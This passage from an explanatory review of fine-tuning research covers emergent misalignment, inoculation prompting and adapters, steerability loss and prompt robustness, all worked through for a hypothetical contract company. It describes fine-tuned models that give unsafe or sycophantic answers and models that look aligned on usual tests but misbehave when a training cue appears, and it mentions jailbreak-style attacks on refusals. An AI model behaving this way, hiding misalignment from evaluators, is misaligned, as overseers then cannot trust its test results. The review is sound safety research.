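Suppose α is −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and the model gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions. The probit of 80% is 0.84. With a slope of 0.63, the out-of-domain value is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84, or 0.03, which converts back to about 51%. With a slope of 0.37 it is −0.19, or about 43%. The same calculation for other in-domain rates gives:

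| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

In each of the 14 domain pairs in the main results, one line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9.

Predicting results for a new model is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the new model's own average. A company could use such a line to tell a serious problem from a mild one, but not to show that a rate is below 1%. It would also need out-of-domain results from other models to fit the line.

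The rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Of the 547,156 answers, 25.4% counted as unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, but only 4.3% did under the stricter definition of misalignment from Betley and colleagues' study. The lines remained under both, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Training fewer layers

Most of the usual training settings moved models along the line without changing its slope. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning or varying weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the spread of a trait mainly by making the model learn less of it. Much of LoRA's apparent protection against forgetting may also have come from learning less.

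The choice of layers to train did change the slope. These models pass signals through a stack of 28 to 64 layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighbouring layers at a time while freezing the rest. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice.

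But a lower slope doesn't always mean less harm. In the table above, the shallower line gives the higher out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 20%. Real lines can also have different intercepts. The researchers therefore matched runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other and compared their out-of-domain rates directly.

Training the last layers gave the lower rate in 63% of 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of 2 points. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, it did so in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. The method is therefore most useful when a bad trait is common in the training domain, and most companies would hope to notice such a trait before deployment.

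The rate of sycophancy outside the training domain was roughly equal to the rate within it, whichever layers were trained. If the contract company's examples taught the model to agree whenever a manager called a clause harmless, it would probably agree just as readily with claims about tax or data security.

Training only the later layers may also limit the spread of useful skills. The researchers trained the same Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again produced shallower slopes, this time for correct answers. A company that wants its model to handle German leases might therefore get less transfer if it trains only those layers.

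### When the training objective matters

Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT throughout, on data chosen for its bad answers. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, started from harmless task data and changed the training objective. They compared SFT, DPO and four alternatives:

- ORPO, which combines SFT with a comparison between better and worse answers
- SFT with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model
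- conditional training, which puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag before each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which names a bad trait in some training prompts

The training data covered mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. The team tested each model with harmful requests, many of them worded to get around refusals, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the training objective made little difference to safety. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, successful attacks had risen most steeply with SFT and DPO. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model got only 60.0% of the mathematics right, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

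The team also gave the models questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, models trained on mathematics with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting increasingly chose answers typical of those traits. With ORPO or the KL penalty, their answers did not change significantly. Models trained on legal reasoning drifted less.

The attack results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. After mathematics training, the success rate averaged over all training budgets and attacks was 8.5% with SFT and 11.5% with the KL penalty, which was supposed to be safer. On the other three datasets, the differences between objectives were within the margin of error. ORPO and DPO also received pairs of safe and unsafe answers that SFT did not, so the extra data may partly explain ORPO's good results. It can't fully explain them, because DPO did badly at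 large budgets despite having such pairs.

The study's largest token budget, 800,000, is small for a business. If a contract and its risk list come to 5,000 tokens, that budget covers 160 contracts, and the company has 1,800 to train on. The company would be well into the range where the objective seemed to matter.

### Naming the bad trait

Suppose some of the old risk lists play down the risks in contracts that the company drafted itself. With inoculation prompting, the company keeps those examples but adds an instruction to each one, such as "Play down the risks in our own drafts." The company leaves the instruction out when it deploys the model.

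In a harmless example of the effect, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the loss on Spanish words is low and training does little to change the model's general habits.

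Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. The model still learned to write insecure code, because the method targets the spread of the trait and not the narrow behaviour. Telling the model that its code often had subtle errors also worked for the insecure code, but a very similar instruction that did not mention errors failed.

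*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested training data that taught a useful skill along with a flaw. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, which they had selected so that those mentioning ambiance always had high scores. They reversed this pattern in the test, so a model that used ambiance as a shortcut would do badly. With the best wording, describing the shortcut in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy.

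The instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In a mathematics task that taught sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the flaw. In four of their five cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the flaw and how much it later helped was between 0.57 and 0.90. This method failed for a model that had only been pre-trained, because none of the instructions produced the flaw.

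The method may also have a downside when the data doesn't contain the flaw. On clean data, it did no significant harm to the main task, but it lowered the IFEval score in one of two tests. A company can also only name a flaw it has noticed, which is a bigger obstacle.

### Misalignment that returns in familiar settings

Dubiński and colleagues showed in April 2026 that several remedies can make a trait harder to detect without removing it. The models passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue from the training data.

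| Model and training | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string in the first three rows, and a note that the answer was for a class in the last. The last row repeats one of Betley and colleagues' controls and shows that the training was not as harmless as it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

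Training on good examples afterwards was a stronger remedy than mixing good and bad examples. It removed nearly all the misalignment, even when the cue was present. Mixing looked just as successful on the usual questions but left far more misalignment.

Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers, some of which were hard to foresee. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction could also bring the trait back.

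On-policy data helped here, as it did with forgetting. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, either from its own inoculated answers or from another model's. When the training instruction was repeated word for word, 11.6% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. When the instructions were only similar, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training answers reduced the misalignment rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

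This may be why Anthropic has had better results in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in RL training, where the model learns from its own answers and reasoning.

For a customized model, the cue may always be present. In deployment, the contract model will read contracts under the same system prompt it saw in training, so testing it with general questions in an empty chat could miss the setting where it misbehaves. The company should ask some of its safety questions under its normal system prompt, with a contract attached.

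### Removing the trait during training

A trigger might be less of a problem if the company could remove it before deployment. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the training instruction with a detachable LoRA correction, or adapter:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the bad trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data.
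3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

During step 2, the first adapter supplies the bad trait, so training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. The method can therefore work on traits that no instruction would produce, such as an ability the model doesn't have yet.

The researchers compared methods on nine tasks, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. In one task, the training data gave dangerous sports advice in French, and the model was meant to learn to use French without learning to give harmful advice. The standard adapter suppressed bad traits strongly but kept less of the good ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength as the model processes text kept more of the good traits but suppressed the bad ones less. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

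The standard adapter had a clearer advantage on hidden triggers. With it, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers in three tasks where inoculation prompting had left many. They also found none with an automated search, which they describe as weak evidence. The variants left some weaker triggers. The examples for step 1 can come from an unrelated source, so a company could reuse one adapter across several projects. It would still have to train a model to misbehave on purpose and would need a model that lets it attach and freeze adapters.

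In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer finds the directions in the model's internal signals that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout training, so that training can't build on them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an intervention of this kind cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

Riché and colleagues got weaker results from concept ablation when the model also had something useful to learn. Averaged over nine tasks, it did worse than both inoculation adapters and inoculation prompting, and a KL penalty did worst. They argue that many earlier tests favour methods that block every kind of carry-over, because nothing in those tests needs to carry over. A company usually wants some of its training to carry over, so it should check how a remedy affects the new skill as well as the rate of harm.

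### From bad data to business data

The controls in these experiments are good evidence that the effect comes from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning itself. Models didn't become misaligned when trained on secure code written for the same requests, or on popular tastes. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary business dataset would have the same effect, because in most of them the researchers deliberately chose or wrote the bad answers. Bad answers in a business dataset may be mistakes, such as a lawyer missing a risk, which are quite different from an assistant quietly sabotaging its user's code.

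Rates such as 20% are therefore probably well above what the contract company should expect, though they aren't an upper limit. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, some questions got more misaligned answers at intermediate shares of insecure code than at higher ones. Even a model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers when a cue was present, and a company could easily have that share of bad examples in an old archive without knowing it.

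The research on refusals is the best guide to the effects of training data with no bad answers. But Qi and colleagues' increases of 11 to 26 points came from models that are now very old, and the newer experiments used models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Commercial suppliers may also screen what customers upload. OpenAI switched off its safety filters for Dubiński and colleagues' research, so an ordinary customer might not have been able to run the same training. However, screening for harmful content can't catch a dataset that weakens refusals but contains no harmful content.

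The contract company can measure this loss directly by giving the base model and the customized model the same few hundred harmful requests, both in an empty chat and inside the company's normal prompt. With 330 requests, it could hardly miss a change like that in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose count of the most harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. A rate of 0.41%, like the one that remained after 10,000 good examples, would produce one or two bad answers on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

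## Experiments on whether a customized model can still be steered

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of training a model toward one kind of answer. In default collapse, the model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model no longer gives other perspectives when asked.

Default collapse can occur without steerability loss. In one experiment, Dierking and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini toward one side of several cultural disagreements. With a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, the default shifted almost completely, yet the model could still take either side on request for more than 80% of the questions. With a much weaker penalty, the default looked about the same, but that share fell below 25%. A company that checked only the models' default answers would have missed this difference.

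### Measuring how far a model moves

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* applies its distance measure to a rewriting task. Simple formulas score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A user's request sets a target score on each scale, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between the target scores and those of the text the model produces.

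Suppose a contract summary scores 0.7 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for length. A manager wants an easier version of the same length, with a difficulty of 0.3. The model returns one that scores 0.4 for difficulty and 0.3 for length.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32.
- Miscalibration is the shortfall in the requested direction divided by the requested change: 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.
- The side-effect score is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved: 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

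A test that asked only whether the summary had become easier to read would give this answer full marks.

Side effects of that size were typical in the study, which used models from 2025 and earlier. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.72, over 2,048 requests. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.40 when it had to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it had to change them in opposite directions.

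Training can also improve steerability. RL reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average steering error from 0.30 to 0.12 on requests to change either difficulty or formality. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the original model had returned the text unchanged for 13% of requests, which produces no side effects. The trained model handled opposite changes about as well as matching ones, but mostly because its side effects on matching ones had worsened.

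Persona benchmarks test opinions and character instead of text properties. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into the system prompt, then asked the model whether it would say other things that a conscientious or careless person might say. Their steerability index is how far the answers move toward the requested extreme, as a fraction of the full range between the two extremes. In simplified form, a model that gives conscientious answers 60% of the time by default and 90% of the time after steering has an index of 0.3.

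More statements generally moved the models further, and more advanced models needed fewer of them. Many models moved more easily in one direction than the other. Part of that asymmetry may come from the index, since a model that starts at 90% can't score above 0.1 when steered toward 100%, however well it follows instructions. This is a problem when comparing a customized model with its base model, because customization usually changes the starting point.

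### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a question as steerable only if the model was told to take each side in turn and gave the matching answer both times. They took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individual choice versus group loyalty and respect for authority versus equal standing.

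The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each run used only about 220 to 250 multiple-choice questions for three epochs. They held back every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics.

With SFT, all three models chose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. Steerability fell later, but only a little later for Llama. The table gives Llama's averages over the twelve runs. A judge model rated the free-form answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

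| Measure | Before | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions, multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free-form default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free-form answers when told to take the opposing side (7 = opposing side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

Forty-eight updates is about a tenth of the first epoch. By the end, the models chose the trained side by default on 99% of the questions about work and family, topics the training never covered, and only 1% of those questions were still steerable.

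Free-form answers stayed steerable for longer than multiple-choice answers. After 1,314 updates, Llama picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the instruction, but its free-form answers still leaned toward the opposing side when the prompt asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form answers remained highly steerable until the last two checkpoints.

The RLHF results were less consistent. In multiple choice, a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model made the default more one-sided and steerability fall faster, as Dierking and colleagues' summary suggests. In free-form answers, however, steerability fell with longer training at every penalty strength, and it ended lower under a strong penalty (4.3) than under the weakest (5.4). The models trained with the strong penalty had mostly kept the base model's default, so steerability can apparently fall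 without the default moving to the trained side. But those models may simply have been damaged, since they gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13% and the judge rejected about three in ten of their free-form answers as malformed.

The default can collapse even when raters disagree. When 25% of the preference labels favoured the other side, RLHF with the weakest penalty moved the default to 93%, about as far as with unanimous labels (92%). When 45% of the labels favoured the other side, the default still reached 70%, although the reward model had learned hardly any difference between the two sides for RL to amplify.

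### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores a request for the opposing view might not recognise which answer fits that view, or it might recognise the answer but still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they showed the model the same question and description of a viewpoint, but asked which answer matched the description instead of asking the model to adopt the viewpoint. They counted failing to recognise the match as "can't", and recognising it but not following the instruction to adopt the viewpoint as "won't".

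Most failures were of the "can't" kind. As Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, its recognition score fell from 76% to 11%. The researchers then trained the twelve collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a view. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, mostly within a few updates. The models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Free-form steerability ended slightly above its original level.

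The repair had some side effects. One model's default fell to 35%, so most of its customization was gone, and another model gave usable free-form answers only 21% of the time. Seven of the twelve models gave the two answer letters a combined probability below 20%, which makes their multiple-choice scores less meaningful. Steerability still averaged 95% in the other five.

It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to recognise the opposing view. A model that picks its trained answer regardless of the prompt will fail the recognition test even if it understands both views. Llama's free-form answers suggest that this explains at least part of the failure, because the model could still write in favour of a view when it no longer picked the matching option.

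A second dataset also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. It contained 719 political survey questions that most very liberal Democrats answered one way and most very conservative Republicans answered the other. Training toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%.

Another possibility is that one-sided training teaches a model to ignore part of its prompt, as happened with the command names in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles. The stated principle never affected the right answer in Dierking and colleagues' training, but it always determined the right answer in the recognition questions. As they acknowledge, the recognition and steering prompts are also worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. If one-sided training is the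 cause, the contract company could get much of the benefit by including some training examples in which the correct answer changes with the instruction.

### Controlling the mix of views

Recognition training makes it easier to move a model away from its default but leaves the default one-sided. This may not suit a company whose users often don't say which view they want. Dierking and colleagues therefore propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear. Training then maximises

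average reward − KL(new‖base)/β − KL(mix of views‖target mix)/η

A smaller η makes the target more binding. For a single prompt, and a model free to represent any policy, the best share for each view is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (its target share)^a, where a = β/(β + η)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would make the contract model read an ambiguous clause in the supplier's favour 98% of the time, but the company wants an even split. Setting a to 0.5 lowers that to 87.5%, and setting it to 0.9 lowers it to about 60%. In theory, answers that favour the same party keep the relative probabilities RLHF would have given them, so the company keeps any other improvements from RLHF.

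A judge model places each sampled answer on a seven-point scale between the two views. An answer gets a bonus if its position on the scale has been rarer in recent samples than in the target mix, and a penalty if it has been more common. Dierking and colleagues tried this in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target mix for another.

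| Run | Rewarded side chosen by default | KL divergence from the target mix |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on achievement, target on authority | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Reward on indulgence, target on individualism | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the reward had its usual effect while the other dimension moved closer to its target. Individualism improved mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many of the individualism questions also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

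The method matches the mix across all relevant prompts, not for each prompt. The contract model could therefore meet an even target by always favouring the supplier on payment clauses and the buyer on delivery clauses. Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### Instruction following after task tuning

Ordinary task training can also weaken instruction following, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, where IFEval scores fell. Instructions that conflict with what a model has learned to do would be a harder test of steering, but IFEval rarely includes them.

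In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly on models that read images. Developers often build these by training a text model on pictures with questions and answers. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B text classification tasks before and after such training. Some instructions used the natural labels, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Others used meaningless labels, such as "foo", or reversed the labels so that the right output for a favourable review was "negative".

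After training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a standard image dataset, both models followed the labelling instructions less well. A typical failure was to write "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" when the prompt allowed only a single word.

The researchers suspected that the cause was training data that never specified an output format. They built 5,000 examples in two versions, one with a format instruction and a matching answer, and one with neither. Models trained with the format instructions did better, both with images and with written captions in place of the images, so the images were not the main cause. Stating the format reduced the damage, but scores still fell below the original model's in every case except text-only training of Llama 2.

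Adding the 5,000 format examples to the standard dataset, so that they made up about 3% of it, also helped. The share of expected label words that appeared in the answers rose from 49.9% to 59.8% for Llama 2 but only from 66.9% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1. A stricter score that also penalises extra words improved for both models. On a 60-question test of image understanding, Llama 2's score fell by one point and Llama 3.1's rose by 3.6.

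These are old models, and putting the right label in the right form is a small part of following instructions. Still, the contract company could easily apply the result. It could state the required format in every training example and add a few dozen contracts with other requests, such as a one-paragraph summary or a table of dates, each with an answer that follows the request.

Customization may also change how much a model relies on the documents in its prompt. Goyal and others, cited by Dierking and colleagues, studied prompts that contradict facts a model has memorised. They found that as instruction fine-tuning went on, models first relied more on the prompt and then less. A contract model that searches recent court decisions could therefore give too little weight to a new ruling that overturns something it learned in pre-training.

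### Turning up the system prompt

If a model follows its system prompt only weakly, a developer can try to strengthen the prompt's effect without more training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice for each token, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference between the two sets of scores:

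final scores = scores with the prompt + α × (scores with the prompt − scores with the default)

Suppose the contract model begins its reply with ordinary prose 10% of the time under the default prompt and 40% of the time when the system prompt asks for a neutral summary. Otherwise it begins with a numbered list. The system prompt multiplies the odds of prose by six. Setting α to 1 multiplies them by six again, which raises the probability of prose to 80%, and setting it to 2 raises it to 96%.

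The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last two columns, the system prompt restricted the model to one field, such as medicine, and told it to refuse anything else.

| α | IFEval | On-topic requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 98.9% | 17.9% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 72.5% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 43.9% | 80.7% |

Llama gained the most on IFEval. The other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points with α at 1 and fell below their starting scores with α at 2. In Dong and colleagues' results, acceptance of on-topic requests fell in all five models as α rose, although they write that the models kept accepting these requests. With α at 1, a contract assistant that behaved like Llama would turn away more than a quarter of the questions it should answer.

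The method works best when the system prompt asks for something the model's training discourages. Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right when told to act as a student who is bad at mathematics. With α at 1 it got 31.5% right, and with α at 2 only 11%. But setting α to 2 also lowered its score when it was told to act as a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the fall in the bad student's score was probably a real loss of ability.

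Running the model twice per token slows generation. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on, with 20.6 million parameters for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, to reproduce the effect in a single run by adjusting the model's internal signals. The add-on receives the instruction and a chosen strength, where 1 imitates an ordinary written instruction and 2 produces a stronger effect. Training needs requests and instructions but no example answers, and took about four GPU-hours for Gemma. With the add-on, the model ran at 96% to 99% of its original speed, compared with 41% to 86% when run twice per token.

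The add-on gives fairly smooth control over style. On personas it had not seen in training, Gemma's average score for expressing the persona was 12 out of 100 with no instruction, 76 with the add-on at strength 1 and 91 at strength 2, compared with 92.5 for an ordinary prompt. The add-on was much worse at precise requirements. Gemma satisfied 53.8% of IFEval prompts with only the add-on at strength 2, compared with 72.8% with the written instruction. Combining the add-on at strength 1 with the written instruction raised the score to 76.9%. This combination improved the scores of five of the six models tested, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 71.9%.

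Both studies used general models, not ones customized for a company's task. This matters because these methods amplify the effect an instruction already has. If the contract model began with prose 10% of the time whether or not the prompt asked for a summary, the two sets of scores would be the same and α would have no effect. Dierking and colleagues' collapsed models may be nearly this unresponsive to instructions on multiple-choice questions, so retraining could work better for them.

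### A separate channel for instructions

A language model normally receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, argue that this makes control fragile. In their example, a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit has to infer from the text so far which one it is continuing. Anyone who can add a few Reddit-like sentences can change that inference, and with it the model's behaviour.

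Their remedy starts in pre-training. They split each document into short segments and describe each segment by some of the features it contains and some it lacks, using a vocabulary of 844 features. A separate encoder reads this description, and the part of the model that writes text can use the encoder's output but can't change it. Because the descriptions contain information about the text to come, the model learns to rely on them. A developer can later steer the model by choosing which features to put in the description.

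The resulting 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, responded more strongly to steering than a version of Pythia-2.8B given further instruction training, and it was more resistant to hostile prompts. It was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much more resistant to hostile prompts, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens.

This method is an option for the supplier of a base model, but not for a contract company, which can't afford to pre-train one. It also limits control to what the chosen features can express. So that users don't have to pick features by hand, Castillo and colleagues trained a small translator that turns one-sentence descriptions into feature settings. Its output had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the settings they had fitted from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. For existing models, they cite a method that adds a separate route for the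 system prompt and leaves the original weights frozen.

### How one-sided a company's data is

Dierking and colleagues caution that their experiments are not meant to describe deployed models, whose developers combine many objectives and values in post-training. The results are therefore weak evidence that a leading commercial model has lost the ability to represent different cultures. They may be more relevant to customization, because a company's dataset can easily be one-sided. For example, all 1,800 of the contract company's examples end in a list of risks.

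There is still reason to expect less damage in the contract model. Its training prompts ask for a list of risks, so a later request for a summary looks different from anything in the training data. In the cultural experiments, the model saw the same kind of question in training and testing, and only the added principle called for a different answer. A closer match to those experiments would be a manager asking for the usual risk review from the buyer's side when every training example took the supplier's.

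The training was also unusually concentrated, with a few hundred questions, one example per update and no other data. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. Because they compared each model with its earlier checkpoints, their results are good evidence that the training caused the loss. Miehling and colleagues' persona benchmark doesn't provide this evidence, since a model that resists a persona may have resisted it before customization.

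The contract company could run a similar comparison with about a hundred requests that depart from the customized model's default, such as neutral summaries and reviews written for the other party. It should test the base model and several checkpoints of the customized one, using the system prompt planned for deployment. Since the default can shift before steerability falls, an early checkpoint may write good risk lists and still follow other requests, though with Llama the company would have had to stop training within the first tenth of an epoch. If a checkpoint fails, the company can show the model a summary and a risk list and ask which is the neutral summary. A correct answer would mean that the model can still tell them apart, but a wrong one would be harder to interpret, because the trained default might also bias the model toward picking the risk list.

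## Stress tests with changed wording, hostile input and activation steering

A stress test keeps the task the same and disturbs the input, for example by rewording the instructions, adding stray characters or inserting text designed to make the model misbehave. The right answer does not change, so a lower score means the model is not robust. As with forgetting, researchers have to run the base model on the same inputs to tell whether customization caused the drop.

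Suppose the contract company's base model finds 60% of the risks in clean contracts and 52% in bad scans of the same contracts. After training, it finds 85% and 68%. The customized model is still the better choice for bad scans, but training has made it less robust, because bad scans now reduce the share of risks it finds by 17 percentage points instead of 8. Testing only the customized model would have shown the 17-point drop but not how much of it came from the training.

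### How much harmless changes move a score

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested general models one at a time, with no before-and-after comparison. Their results are still a useful guide to how much small changes can matter. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The changes were of four types:

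- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces and missing common words
- padding, such as five quotation marks at each end of the prompt
- added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average, under the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
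|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level losses are less serious than they look, because the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of getting typos, far more than most users would make. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4.3 points under that change. Padding is more worrying for anyone using a small model, because software often adds stray characters when it pastes a document into a prompt. Five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, while five spaces made no difference.

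Some of these losses probably come from how answers were scored, since the quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, well below chance, when the prompt included worked examples. On HumanEval, scores collapsed almost completely under word-level changes because the models copied the misspellings into their code, which then failed to run. A company whose software reads the model's output would have the same problem, even if the model had understood the request.

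An average can also hide changes in individual answers, since a new wording may correct one mistake while causing another. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in each model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose two models both score 80%. One gets the same 80% of questions right however they are worded, while the other gets each question right under 80% of its wordings. The total variance is 0.16 for both, but it lies entirely between questions for the first model and entirely within questions for the second. In the experiments, variance within questions made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and some answers might have changed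 even with the same wording.

Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. Its average loss under three word-level changes fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Paraphrases did little harm in most of these tests, but Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions. He also tested finished models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each model reworded the questions for the other. He found that the rewording sometimes added or left out information, so some questions may have become harder or changed meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases were probably more faithful, though they may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. A company that generates paraphrases with a model should have someone read a sample.

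### Whether tuning makes a model more sensitive to wording

Studies don't suggest that developers' own post-training fixes models' sensitivity to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves this sensitivity largely intact. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording after its chat training than before.

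Customization is usually much narrower than this. A company often trains on one task with one fixed instruction, which could make the model depend on that exact wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this by comparing models before and after SFT on search relevance. Each of the 10,000 training examples paired a query with a passage, which the model had to label "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and the instruction stayed the same throughout each training run. Choi gave the model several unseen paraphrases of the instruction and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of its scores across them. If a contract model found 60%, 70% and 80% of the risks under three wordings, its sensitivity would be 10 points.

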